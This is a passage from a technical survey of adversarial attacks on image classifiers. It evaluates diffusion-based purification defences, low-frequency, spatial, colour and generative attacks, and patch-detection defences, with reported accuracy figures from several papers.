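The usual argument for diffusion purification is that the purifier produces only natural images. With a perfect diffusion model, the probability that an input x becomes the output x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)))

where p is the density of natural images and α falls as the noise increases. An unnatural image has a density close to zero, so the purifier should almost never produce it. Kassis and colleagues object that a real purifier replaces the true score with a neural network, which an attacker can exploit like any other. They support this with a theorem about what an exact attack does.

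Let q(x̂ | x) be the probability density with which the purifier turns x into x̂. The attacker wants to raise the average probability of a wrong answer:

Q(x) = ∫ Pr(wrong | x̂) · q(x̂ | x) dx̂

For a fixed output x̂, the classifier's answer does not depend on x. The gradient is therefore

∇Q(x) = ∫ Pr(wrong | x̂) · ∇q(x̂ | x) dx̂

An attacker who follows this gradient is changing which outputs the purifier is likely to produce. The density q is too complicated to differentiate directly. However, the output is also a function g(x, n) of the input and some random noise n, and the distribution of the noise does not depend on x. The same gradient is thus

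∇Q(x) = E[∇Pr(wrong | g(x, n))]

EOT estimates this quantity by averaging gradients through the purifier and classifier, so the ordinary adaptive attack already targets the purifier's output distribution.

The weights of the score network stay fixed during the attack. Kassis and colleagues write that the attacker optimises them and "implicitly controls the purification path", but their notation only means that the network's behaviour depends on the image it receives.

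The two gradients are equal for any sufficiently smooth random preprocessor, including a perfect diffusion model or a preprocessor that only adds noise. With a perfect model, every output would be a natural image, but the attacker could make it more likely that the output is one the classifier gets wrong. The theorem therefore does not establish that the outputs become unnatural or that errors in the score network are to blame. Those claims depend on experiments, as does the claim that an attacker limited to 8/255 can change the outputs enough to matter.

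The theorem suggests that attackers may not need specialised techniques against diffusion purifiers. Kassis and colleagues tested this by running DiffAttack and DiffHammer with corrected gradients. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, neither did noticeably better than the plain attack. Against GDMP, DiffAttack succeeded on six more images out of 256 than the plain attack, while DiffHammer did much worse. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy was 42.2% under DiffAttack and 32.8% under the plain attack.

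### Scoring a random purifier

With a random purifier, the system can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a tester must decide what counts as a successful attack. The table gives the probability that a tester counts an attacked image as correctly classified, assuming that the system has a fixed chance of mislabelling the image each time it purifies and classifies it. For the vote, the table also assumes that the system gives a wrong answer only when at least six of the ten copies are mislabelled.

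| Chance of failure per run | One run | No failure in ten runs | Majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |
| 80% | 20% | under 0.01% | 3% |

If an image is misclassified in one of every five purification runs, a single run classifies it correctly 80% of the time. Over many runs, worst-case scoring almost always counts the image as a failure, while a majority vote almost always classifies it correctly. Once the failure rate exceeds one half, voting makes the attack more likely to succeed than it would be in a single run.

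Most early tests purified the final attack image only once. Kassis and colleagues argue that this overstates robustness when an attacker can try again. A spammer can send the same picture thousands of times, and one failure of the filter may be enough. DiffHammer therefore introduced worst-case scoring, which counts an attack as successful if the defence fails in any of several runs.

Worst-case scoring has the opposite bias and understates robustness, as Kassis and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides. In the version they used on CIFAR-10, the tester purifies ten copies after each attack step, for up to 100 steps, so the attacker gets up to 1,000 tries. An image that is misclassified on only 0.5% of runs would survive all 1,000 less than 1% of the time, even if the attack made no progress. The clean accuracy reported beside these scores comes from a single run, so the gap between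 the two overstates the effect of the perturbation.

They recommend majority voting, in which the defender purifies several copies of an image and returns the most common label. This changes the defence as well as the scoring, and it takes longer. On one A100 graphics processor, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 seconds for ten and 26.5 seconds for 128.

Du and colleagues prefer to save the finished attack images and average the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. To measure how much single runs vary by chance, they repeated a test three times on the same 60 images. Single runs gave robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%, while averaging over 50 runs gave accuracies between 55% and 58%. The same check on DiffAttack's images gave DiffPure 61.6% accuracy, well above the 46.9% originally reported, which shows that careless scoring can overstate the strength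 of an attack as well as a defence.

### Results within the usual bounds

Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with DiffGrad on 256 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used a perturbation bound of 8/255 and a vote over ten copies for CIFAR-10, and a bound of 4/255 and a vote over eight copies for ImageNet.

| Data and classifier | Purifier | Clean accuracy with vote | Worst case | Majority vote |
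|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 91.02% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 92.19% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 75.00% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

A result near 40% on 256 images has a margin of error of about six points either way, but Du and colleagues got similar figures with their own code. DiffPure kept 41.8% accuracy under PGD with a smaller classifier on 510 CIFAR-10 images. On 100 ImageNet images, it kept 34% with a WideResNet-50-2 and 22% with a ResNet-50.

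These results make DiffPure a partial defence at best. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an adversarially trained network without a purifier kept 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same bound.

Voting over more purified copies recovers some accuracy. With 128 copies, DiffPure kept 47.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GDMP kept 32.8%, even though the attacker also averaged gradients over 128 draws. Kassis and colleagues suggest that ordinary attacks change individual pixels sharply, and that the purifier's noise weakens these changes on many of the random paths.

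Exact gradients lowered accuracy even more for an older kind of purifier, which uses an energy-based model. The model assigns low "energy" to natural images, and the purifier takes 1,500 small random steps towards lower energy. When Du and colleagues tested a version with smooth gradients, its accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA but 6.1% under PGD with exact gradients.

### MimicDiffusion and the missing second derivatives

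MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the reverse stage, so an attacker can influence the output only through the steering. Each steering step uses a gradient to move the current image closer to the input. To compute how the input affects the output, the attacker has to differentiate that gradient, which requires second derivatives.

A one-pixel example shows how the second derivative gets lost. Let z be the current value, x the input, and D = ½(z − x)² the distance. The gradient of D with respect to z is z − x, and a step of size 0.1 gives

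z′ = z − 0.1(z − x)

Raising x by 10 raises z′ by 1, so the true derivative is 0.1. By default, however, common software treats the computed gradient z − x as a fixed number, so it calculates a derivative of zero and the attacker has no gradient to follow.

MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67% with a WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% after restoring the missing derivatives. This comparison overstates the effect of the gradients, because the lower figure also reflects worst-case scoring over 128 copies. Under a majority vote, accuracy was 25.78%. Voting usually favours the defender, so better gradients must explain most of the drop. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, MimicDiffusion scored 27.73% under the vote, 20 points less than the older DiffPure with the same number of copies.

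Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, found the same mistake in tests of CLIPure, which purifies images by optimisation using CLIP. The reported accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack were 91.1% and 88.0%. Both fell to 0% once the attack kept the second derivatives.

### A low-frequency attack built from filters

DiffPure with a large vote still classified nearly half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. To defeat it, Kassis and colleagues adapted UnMarker, which Kassis and Hengartner had developed to remove the watermarks that identify deepfakes. UnMarker changes an image with a chain of learned filters and searches for the changes that best destroy the watermark. The new attack uses the same filters but searches for changes that make the classifier fail.

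This attack smooths the image using a separate set of averaging weights, called a kernel, for each pixel. An ordinary smoothing filter uses the same kernel at every pixel, so a blur strong enough to change the label would spoil the whole picture. With separate kernels, the attacker can smooth strongly where people will hardly notice and leave other places alone. For example, if three neighbouring pixels have values 90, 100 and 120, weights of 0, 1 and 0 leave the middle pixel at 100, weights of ½, ½ and 0 lower it to 95, and weights of 0, ½ and ½ raise it to 110. An additional rule keeps edges sharp by reducing the weight of neighbours with very different colours.

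Averaging alone cannot make a pixel brighter or darker than everything around it. The attacker therefore also adds a modification δ directly to the image before filtering, and the filters spread it out. For example, if the attacker adds 12 to one pixel, and the filters at that pixel and at its neighbours on either side each give the modified pixel a weight of one third, all three pixels rise by 4.

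The attacker learns δ and the kernels together by solving

minimise M(f(g(F(x + δ))), y) + c · max(LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0)

where F is the chain of filters, g the purifier and f the classifier. M is the score of the correct class y minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. LPIPS compares two images by a neural network's responses to them. The second term is zero while the LPIPS distance is at most 0.05, and a very large constant c makes it grow steeply beyond that. The attack runs as follows.

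1. Set δ to zero and let every kernel leave its pixel unchanged, so that the attack starts from the original image.
2. Add δ and apply the filters one after another. The CIFAR-10 version has four, covering neighbourhoods of 5 by 5, 7 by 7, 5 by 5 and 3 by 3 pixels.
3. Purify many copies of the result with different noise and classify each one.
4. Stop if the vote gives a wrong label and the LPIPS distance is at most 0.05.
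5. Otherwise, compute exact gradients, average them over the copies, adjust δ and all the kernels, and return to step 2.

### Why voting does not cancel the change

Each noisy copy of an attacked image contains fresh noise but the same adversarial change, so averaging over many copies cancels the noise and leaves the change. Voting alone therefore removes neither high-frequency nor low-frequency adversarial changes.

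When the diffusion model denoises each noisy copy of the image, it usually erases a faint perturbation that varies from pixel to pixel, because such a perturbation is hard to distinguish from the noise. A perturbation of the same size shared by a large block of pixels stands out from the noise and resembles ordinary shading, so the model is likely to reproduce it in most copies.

The classifier is therefore likely to make the same mistake on most copies. If the failure rate per copy reaches 80%, a vote of ten copies gives the right answer only about 3% of the time, and using more copies lowers that further.

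### Results of the low-frequency attack

The table shows accuracy under a majority vote, with 128 copies for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Each test again used 256 images.

| Data and classifier | DiffPure, no attack | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, no attack | GDMP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.19% | 2.73% | 93.36% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 3.13% | 92.19% | 0.39% |
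| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.54% | 0.00% | 73.05% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 0.00% | 71.88% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 0.00% | 75.00% | 0.39% |

The best result, 3.13%, is eight images out of 256. A larger sample could move these figures by a few points at most, not enough to change the outcome. Placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network did not help either, as accuracy fell to 0.78%. StAdv, which shifts pixels instead of smoothing them, also defeated the vote but visibly damaged ImageNet photographs.

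### What the LPIPS limit allows

The low-frequency attack makes smoother changes than AutoAttack and limits them by LPIPS distance instead of an l_infinity bound. On CIFAR-10 with 128 copies, DiffPure kept 47.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and about 3% under the low-frequency attack, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of smoothness from that of larger changes. Separating them would require running both attacks under both limits.

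Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object that the low-frequency attack limits the LPIPS distance but not the l_infinity size. In their tests, a PGD attack with a bound of 4/255 had an LPIPS distance of 0.0258, about half the limit Kassis and colleagues set. When Wang and colleagues limited the low-frequency attack to the same distance, it succeeded against DiffPure on 53.0% of 500 images, compared with 63.6% for PGD. However, they computed the adversarial images on a different purifier, so the test does not show what either attack achieves with DiffPure's own gradients.

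The objection matters for claims of robustness within a bound. A defender who promises robustness only within 8/255 can set aside the low-frequency results, but still has to accept the figures of 39% to 48% under AutoAttack. The LPIPS limit is more relevant to a defender who wants the model to be right whenever a person would be, provided that people do not notice the changes. Kassis and colleagues took the threshold of 0.05 from earlier work and published sample images, but did not run a new study with human viewers.

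### Purification by optimisation

Wesego and Rooshenas offer the most encouraging result for defenders. Their purifier, TARO, has no single reverse pass. It repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target built from two denoised versions. For the fine version u_f, TARO adds a little noise to the current image and removes it, which keeps detail but may also keep some of the attack. For the coarse version u_c, it uses more noise, which removes more of both. The target is

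u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

When γ is 1.5, a pixel that is 100 in the coarse version and 110 in the fine version has a target of 115, so the target exaggerates the detail that distinguishes the two versions.

Wesego and Rooshenas ran the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 against a variant called TARO-2-AA, which adds a learned model of what perturbations look like, taken from their earlier defence AAOpt. The table shows the results for 64 images, averaged over three trials.

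| Purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0% |
| DiffPure with a newer diffusion model | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.1% |

The first two rows confirm that the attack defeats standard purifiers when another group runs it. The other two could mean that optimisation resists low-frequency changes, or that the attack needs adapting to it. TARO-2-AA's clean accuracy in other tests was about 93%, so the attack had hardly any effect. Its accuracy was 94.7% on low-frequency attack images computed against DiffPure. Attacking TARO-2-AA directly lowered accuracy by less than five points from that figure, or about three images in 64. Such a small gain from access to the defence can be a sign of poor gradients.

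The way the attack computed gradients made a large difference elsewhere in the same paper. Plain TARO, without the learned model, kept 88.3% accuracy under PGD with a simplified gradient and a bound of 8/255. It kept 71.1% under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole optimisation. TARO-2-AA kept 87.5% in that harder test, which used 128 images. This result is better evidence for the defence than the low-frequency one.

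The learned model of perturbations may also be a weakness, because Wesego and Rooshenas trained it on generated attacks, and an attacker could look for changes unlike those in the training set. Plain TARO does not depend on such a set, but it had more trouble with l_2 attacks, keeping only 69.2% at a bound of 0.5. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute this to smoother and more widely spread changes. The low-frequency attack also produces such changes, but they ran it only on the variant with the learned model.

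## Attacks that change shape, colour or content

Attackers can also bend a picture, recolour it or replace it with a new one. An l_p norm is a poor measure of such changes. Moving the sharp edge in a row of pixels (0, 0, 0, 240, 240, 240) one pixel to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 240, 240), which changes one value by 240 levels. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled to between 0 and 1, moving a full-height edge between black and white by one pixel gives an l_2 norm of about 26. That is more than twice the norm from changing every value by eight levels, yet the picture looks the same. On a soft gradient that rises by one level per pixel, the same movement changes each value by only one level. The norm therefore depends on the picture's contrast as well as on how far anything moved.

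Smoothing does not undo the movement. If a filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the original row becomes (0, 0, 80, 160, 240, 240) and the altered row becomes (0, 0, 0, 80, 160, 240). The largest pixel difference between the two rows falls from 240 levels to 80, but the edge is still one pixel too far right.

### Bending the picture with StAdv

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced StAdv, which gives every pixel i its own displacement (Δu_i, Δv_i). The new pixel takes its value from the displaced position (u, v) in the original image. That position usually falls between pixels, so StAdv mixes the four nearest ones:

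x′(i) = Σ x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

where q runs over those four pixels and (u_q, v_q) is the position of q. If a pixel with value 100 has a neighbour on the right with value 180, a displacement of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives 0.75 · 100 + 0.25 · 180 = 120. The result changes gradually with the displacement, so the attacker can use gradients to solve

minimise L_adv + τ · L_flow

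L_adv is the amount by which the highest other class score exceeds the target's score, or zero once the target is ahead. L_flow keeps the bending smooth:

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

where q runs over the neighbours of each pixel p. This term penalises neighbours that move differently, whatever the distance they move. Shifting the whole picture therefore costs nothing.

StAdv made undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks output the attacker's chosen label for more than 98% of images. The displacements were largest near edges, which follows from the formula because mixing four equal pixels gives the same value.

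The smoothness penalty does not always produce a gentle bend. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that attacks of this kind tend to swap pixels within small regions rather than deform the overall shape, whatever the value of τ. A denoiser might remove such local scrambling as unusual texture, so StAdv probably evades preprocessing best when it moves whole stretches of an edge together.

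Moving an edge violates the assumption that perturbations are small and fragile. It also defeats the frequency form of the pattern assumption. The difference between the original and altered images is a thin line, which is rich in high frequencies, but the preprocessor receives only the altered image, where the edge looks ordinary. A filter that removed this edge's high frequencies would blur every other edge too. To undo the attack, a preprocessor would have to infer the edge's original position, and the altered image may contain no clue to it.

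Xiao and colleagues applied a 3 by 3 mean filter to StAdv images computed without the filter. On CIFAR-10, it restored accuracy to 45% for one network and 50% for another, compared with the roughly 70% for FGSM and 80% for C&W that they cite from similar tests. The filter probably helped this much because L_adv stops falling once the target class has the highest score, which leaves many images close to the decision boundary. When they added the filter to the network and attacked the two together, StAdv again succeeded on nearly every image.

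### StAdv against diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues presented purification as a defence that makes no assumptions about the form of the attack, and they used StAdv as one test of this. DiffPure's 55.0% accuracy against StAdv on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test used approximate gradients and purified each finished image only once.

The noise in DiffPure gives some protection against very small displacements. For example, a noise level might reduce an edge's contrast from 1.0 to 0.95 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Moving a 16-pixel stretch of the edge by one pixel then changes 16 values by 0.95. Together, these changes are about 12 times as strong as the noise, so the diffusion model will probably redraw the edge in its new place. A movement of a tenth of a pixel is only 1.2 times as strong as the noise, and many purified copies will lose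 it, so an attacker who faces DiffPure has to move edges further.

Kassis and colleagues found the same with exact gradients. StAdv defeated every purified system they attacked with it, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even when the defender took a majority vote over many purified copies. Defeating the majority vote required large displacements, which visibly damaged the ImageNet photographs. Gentler settings preserved the photographs better, but the attack then failed to converge. On CIFAR-10 the damage was unnoticeable because 32-by-32-pixel images look blurry anyway.

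Kassis and colleagues therefore rejected StAdv as a practical attack on high-resolution images and developed their filter-based low-frequency attack instead. They support their claim about visibility with sample images but no human ratings. Visible warping matters most where a person inspects the inputs. In an automated system, a visibly warped photograph that people can still recognise is a successful attack.

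Purifiers are also unlikely to restore a warped image. Wang and colleagues mapped how purifiers respond to ordinary pixel perturbations and found that purifiers rarely recover the original image. In most places they smooth the perturbation, which weakens or redirects it. Smoothing can reduce a pixel perturbation enough to restore the correct label, but it does not move a displaced edge back to its original position.

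### Rotations and translations

An attacker can also move every pixel by the same rule. To turn a picture by an angle θ and shift it by (a, b), the attacker gives the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, the value found at

(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b)

The attacker chooses only a rotation angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. With 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, there are 775 combinations, few enough to try them all. The search needs no gradients, so hiding the preprocessor's gradients does not help the defence. Limits on the angle and the shifts keep the image plausible.

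These changes are very large under any l_p norm. Rotating a 224 by 224 picture by 10 degrees moves its corners by almost 28 pixels. But the result looks like an ordinary photograph taken with a slightly tilted camera, so it contains no high-frequency noise, improbable texture or conspicuous region for a defence to detect or a denoiser to remove. A purifier would have to straighten and centre the picture, which requires information about how the scene should look, and many objects have no single correct orientation.

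Random resizing and padding moves the picture by up to 32 pixels, so it may stop an attacker from relying on one exact shift, but it does not change the picture's angle.

### One colour mapping for the whole image

ReColorAdv leaves every pixel in place and changes its colour with a function h that is the same everywhere:

x′(i) = h(x(i))

If the colour mapping h turns one shade of red slightly more orange, it does so wherever that shade appears. The attacker optimises h by gradient descent. The result stays plausible because the attacker limits how far each colour may move and adds a penalty when h moves similar colours in different directions.

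Areas of uniform colour stay uniform, so the attack adds no speckle, and mean and median filters leave the new colours of these areas unchanged. If h changes each red, green and blue value by at most 8/255, the altered image also lies within the usual l_infinity bound. The attack therefore violates the frequency form of the pattern assumption without necessarily violating the assumption that perturbations are small. Undoing it would require information about the original colours. A purifier might correct a blue banana, but it has no basis for changing a car from one shade of red to another.

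Colour changes are a known weakness of both DiffPure and the smoothing-based defence for CLIP. Colour attacks also transfer to other networks better than pixel noise does. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) tested NCF, which alters only the colour distribution of a photograph. NCF images made using a ResNet-50 fooled that network 74.8% of the time and a ResNet adversarially trained to resist pixel noise 28.2% of the time. Images made with PGD, which adds pixel noise, fooled the first network 99.4% of the time and the second 4.9%.

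### Moving brightness between pixels

A Wasserstein-bounded attack limits how much brightness the attacker moves and how far. It treats an image as a pile of sand, with more sand on brighter pixels and a total of 1. The Wasserstein distance between images x and x′ is the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

W(x, x′) = min Σ_i Σ_j T_ij · C_ij

Here T_ij is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the distance between those pixels. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in x′. Moving a tenth of the total brightness by one pixel adds 0.1 to the distance between the images, as does moving a hundredth of it by ten pixels. The attacker takes gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss and, after each step, brings the image back within the allowed distance.

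This limit permits a large change to a single pixel if the brightness comes from a neighbouring pixel, so the attack violates the assumption that each value changes only a little. The attack is less suited to evading filters, because moving brightness across the picture to create broad shading uses more of the limit than creating flicker between neighbouring pixels.

Smoothing greatly reduces the pixel changes made by such short movements. Moving an amount m from one pixel to the next produces the change (−m, +m), which a three-pixel average turns into (−m/3, 0, 0, +m/3). A filter may therefore weaken a Wasserstein attack designed without accounting for it. An attacker who knows the filter can use the same budget to move whole edges, a change that survives smoothing. To undo this, a preprocessor would have to determine where the brightness came from, just as it would have to find the original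 position of an edge after StAdv.

### Searching among generated images

All these attackers start from a particular picture and stay close to it in some sense. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines an unrestricted attack as one that replaces the picture with a synthetic image that has the same meaning for people but not for the model.

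The attacker takes a generator G that draws images of a requested class y from a random vector z, and searches for a vector that solves

maximise L(f(G(z, y)), y)

The result stays plausible because the generator has learned to generate images of class y. The search resembles the reparameterisation attack on Defense-GAN, except that the image does not have to stay close to an original.

Generated images violate the statistical form of the pattern assumption, because a good generator already produces probable images. A purifier could restore the right label only by changing one natural-looking image into another that the classifier happens to label correctly.

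Collins and colleagues discuss unaltered photographs that fool classifiers, apparently because the classifiers rely on misleading context. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough. These photographs contain no perturbation for a purifier to remove.

### Diffusion models as attackers

Recent attackers mostly use diffusion models, the same kind of model that powers the best purifiers. AdvDiff generates an image from noise and, at each step, adds a push from the classifier under attack:

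direction = ∇ log p(x_t | y) + s · ∇ log p(y′ | x_t)

Here x_t is the noisy image, y the class to generate, y′ the wrong label the attacker wants, and s the strength of the guidance. The first term makes the image look like class y, and the second makes the classifier output y′.

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several purifiers against AdvDiff and DiffAttack. This DiffAttack alters the internal code of a real photograph and is different from Kang and colleagues' attack on purifiers, which has the same name. The table shows the percentage of attacked images classified correctly by a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

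| Purifier | AdvDiff, CIFAR-10 | AdvDiff, ImageNet | DiffAttack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 21.56 | 24.82 | 59.15 |
| GDMP | 26.68 | 26.74 | 62.33 |
| MimicDiffusion | 23.23 | 25.35 | 60.17 |
| Blurring and super-resolution | 33.97 | 42.21 | 65.51 |

With DiffPure, accuracy on images generated without adversarial guidance was above 91% on both datasets, so AdvDiff removed most of that accuracy. DiffAttack lowered accuracy by only nine points, from 68.22%. Dai and colleagues suggest that DiffAttack behaves more like an ordinary perturbation because it starts from real photographs. Neither attack, as they describe it, was adapted to the purifier, so an adaptive version could well do better.

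They attribute the AdvDiff result to the attacker generating the images with the same diffusion models that the purifiers use, which makes the adversarial changes hard for the purifiers to remove. Their own defence, in the last row, blurs the image and then restores detail with a different diffusion model, trained to sharpen pictures. The gain is consistent with their explanation, but the blurring may also have caused it. Their defence also blocks gradients by design, so its strong results against gradient attacks are weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who works around the block.

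In Collins and colleagues' version of this attack, however, images generated with and without the push hardly differed, so the attack amounted to adding a small perturbation to a generated image. Both accounts may be right. The diffusion model cleans the image between pushes, so any perturbation left at the end is one that survives this cleaning. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists another attack that does this deliberately by running PGD and passing the image through a diffusion model at each step.

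NatADiff, the attack by Collins and colleagues, changes the content more visibly. It steers the diffusion model with a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one, so the image picks up features of the wrong class. It also averages the classifier's gradient over transformed copies of the image, which suppresses fragile pixel noise. When the wrong class was most similar to the true class, images generated against a ResNet-50 fooled that model 99.3% of the time and the adversarially trained ResNet 65.3%.

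Collins and colleagues also tested DiffPure on images from ACA, which changes a photograph's content by altering its latent representation in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They had generated the images using a ResNet-50 without the purifier. On average, 52.9% of the images were misclassified without DiffPure and 57.3% with it. Purification can make the classifier misclassify an image it would otherwise have got right, and here it apparently caused more errors than it corrected.

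Researchers have done less work on text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* notes that nobody has published an adaptive attack that breaks either of the two main diffusion purifiers for text. The survey treats this as a gap in testing, so it is not evidence that those purifiers are robust.

### Does the true label survive?

An attacker who may change anything could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The classifier would then be right to answer "dog", so counting this as an attack would understate robustness. A rotation can also change the correct label, since a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. Akhtar and colleagues exclude such cases with a definition that requires an adversarial image to be one that people would still accept as the original class. No formula describes the set of images that meet this requirement, so researchers have to approximate it.

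Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original photograph beside its StAdv version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 comparisons, people chose the StAdv version 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. This is good evidence that the bending was hard to see. But a realistic picture of a different object would also score well, so the question does not directly test whether the original label still fits. The attack was also run against an undefended network, and the ratings do not apply to the much larger displacements needed against DiffPure.

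Limiting the LPIPS distance is cheaper than running a human study. Kassis and colleagues warn that with a limit looser than their 0.05, visibly altered images could count as successes. An image with a small LPIPS distance from the original usually keeps its label, but a tilted photograph can be far from the original and still show the same object. LPIPS also cannot be used on an image generated from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with.

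Researchers often treat the class they requested as the true label of a generated image. Dai and colleagues measured high accuracy on images generated without the attacker's push, which shows that the diffusion model usually produces the requested class under those conditions, but not that it still does when the push is applied.

In the NatADiff experiments, Collins and colleagues varied the weight given to the prompt that names both classes. As the weight rose from 0 to 0.5, the average attack success rate over nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%. At high weights, however, some images contained both objects and others showed only the wrong one, so part of the apparent gain came from images whose true label had changed. Collins and colleagues chose a weight of 0.2, where they found neither problem on inspection and the success rate was 56.8%. They also concede that visible flaws inflated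 the success of their targeted attacks on one large network.

Researchers' own inspection of the images is weaker evidence than ratings from people who do not know the intended label. The doubt is greatest when the attacker chooses a similar class, as in NatADiff's most successful version, because a picture between two similar breeds of dog may have no clear label. In a better test, independent raters would name the object in both clean and attacked images. If an attack fools the classifier on 70% of images, and raters no longer see the original class in a fifth of those, the real success rate is 56%.

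Even a perfect check on labels does not determine which attacks to test. A defender could tune a preprocessor to resist StAdv but have no protection against adversarial snow, wood grain or elastic warping. ImageNet-UA, a suite of attacks on ImageNet classifiers, includes all three and measures robustness to attacks the defender did not prepare for. The strength of each attack is adjustable, and results are meaningful only when people can still recognise the object.

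## Adversarial patches and the defences that look for them

A patch attack changes only one small region of an image, but it can change that region in any way. The attacker chooses a mask m, which is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and overwrites the pixels there with a patch p:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Patch pixels can take any value, so only the patch's area limits the attacker. Patches suit physical attacks because anyone can print one as a sticker and put it in front of a camera.

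*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) describes two early attacks. The first printable patch was made with EOT to work in many scenes and from many angles, but it had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. LaVAN, a digital attack, needs to cover only about 2%, but each patch stops working if it is moved even slightly.

In tests by Naseer and colleagues, LaVAN patches of 42 by 42 pixels reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. Total variation minimisation raised accuracy to at most 14.5%, JPEG compression at quality 30 raised it to 45.0%, and a median filter raised it to 63.9%. Other defences were designed to find the patch and remove it.

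### Looking for sharp edges

Local gradient smoothing (LGS), a defence by Naseer and colleagues, assumes that pixel values change unusually sharply inside a patch. "Gradient" here means the difference in value between neighbouring pixels, not the gradient of the loss.

1. For each pixel, measure how fast the image changes horizontally (a) and vertically (b), and combine the two as √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²).
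2. Rescale the results so that the smallest in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. Call this map g.
3. Divide g into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. If a block's average is 0.1 or less, set g to 0 there.
4. Darken what remains by computing

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg)

where λ sets the strength and λg cannot exceed 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel of value 200 with g = 0.3 drops to 62, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. At this setting, accuracy was 70.9% under the LaVAN attack and 71.1% on clean images.

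An attacker can put a lot of texture in a patch without exceeding the threshold. If the sharpest change in an image is 200 brightness levels per pixel and the flattest area has none, LGS ignores any block whose average change is at most 20 levels per pixel.

### Looking for influence or disorder

Digital watermarking, a defence Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, computes how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's loss, looks for a dense cluster of influential pixels, and masks it. Despite the name, it adds no watermark. A successful patch should form such a cluster, but in a clean image the most influential region is usually the object, so the defence may mask it. When Naseer and colleagues tested the defence, accuracy was 67.7% under attack and only 52.8% on clean images.

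Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for disorder instead. They slide a window across the image and compute its entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of pixels in the window with value k. A uniform window has an entropy of 0 bits, one with four equally common values has 2 bits, and one with 256 equally common values has 8 bits. The patches they examined had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than crops from natural images. Jedi marks a window as suspicious if its entropy exceeds

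μ + (w₁ + w₂) σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for clean images, w₁ reflects the defender's tolerance for false alarms, and w₂ adjusts for the current image. Natural edges can also exceed the threshold, so Jedi discards scattered windows. An autoencoder then expands the remaining clusters into a full patch shape, and Jedi fills that shape with colours from its surroundings. On ImageNet, a patch lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.1% to 39.3%, and Jedi raised it to 64.3%.

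### Attacks computed through the defences

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested LGS and digital watermarking on ImageNet with the same networks as the original papers. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image, which makes the attack weaker. They first ran many-step FGSM on the classifier alone, then repeated it with the defence included. For digital watermarking, they used BPDA with the identity as the stand-in. For LGS, they computed the gradient of the darkening step directly, which was enough for the attack even though the blocks and threshold have no useful gradient. The table shows the percentage of attacked images classified correctly.

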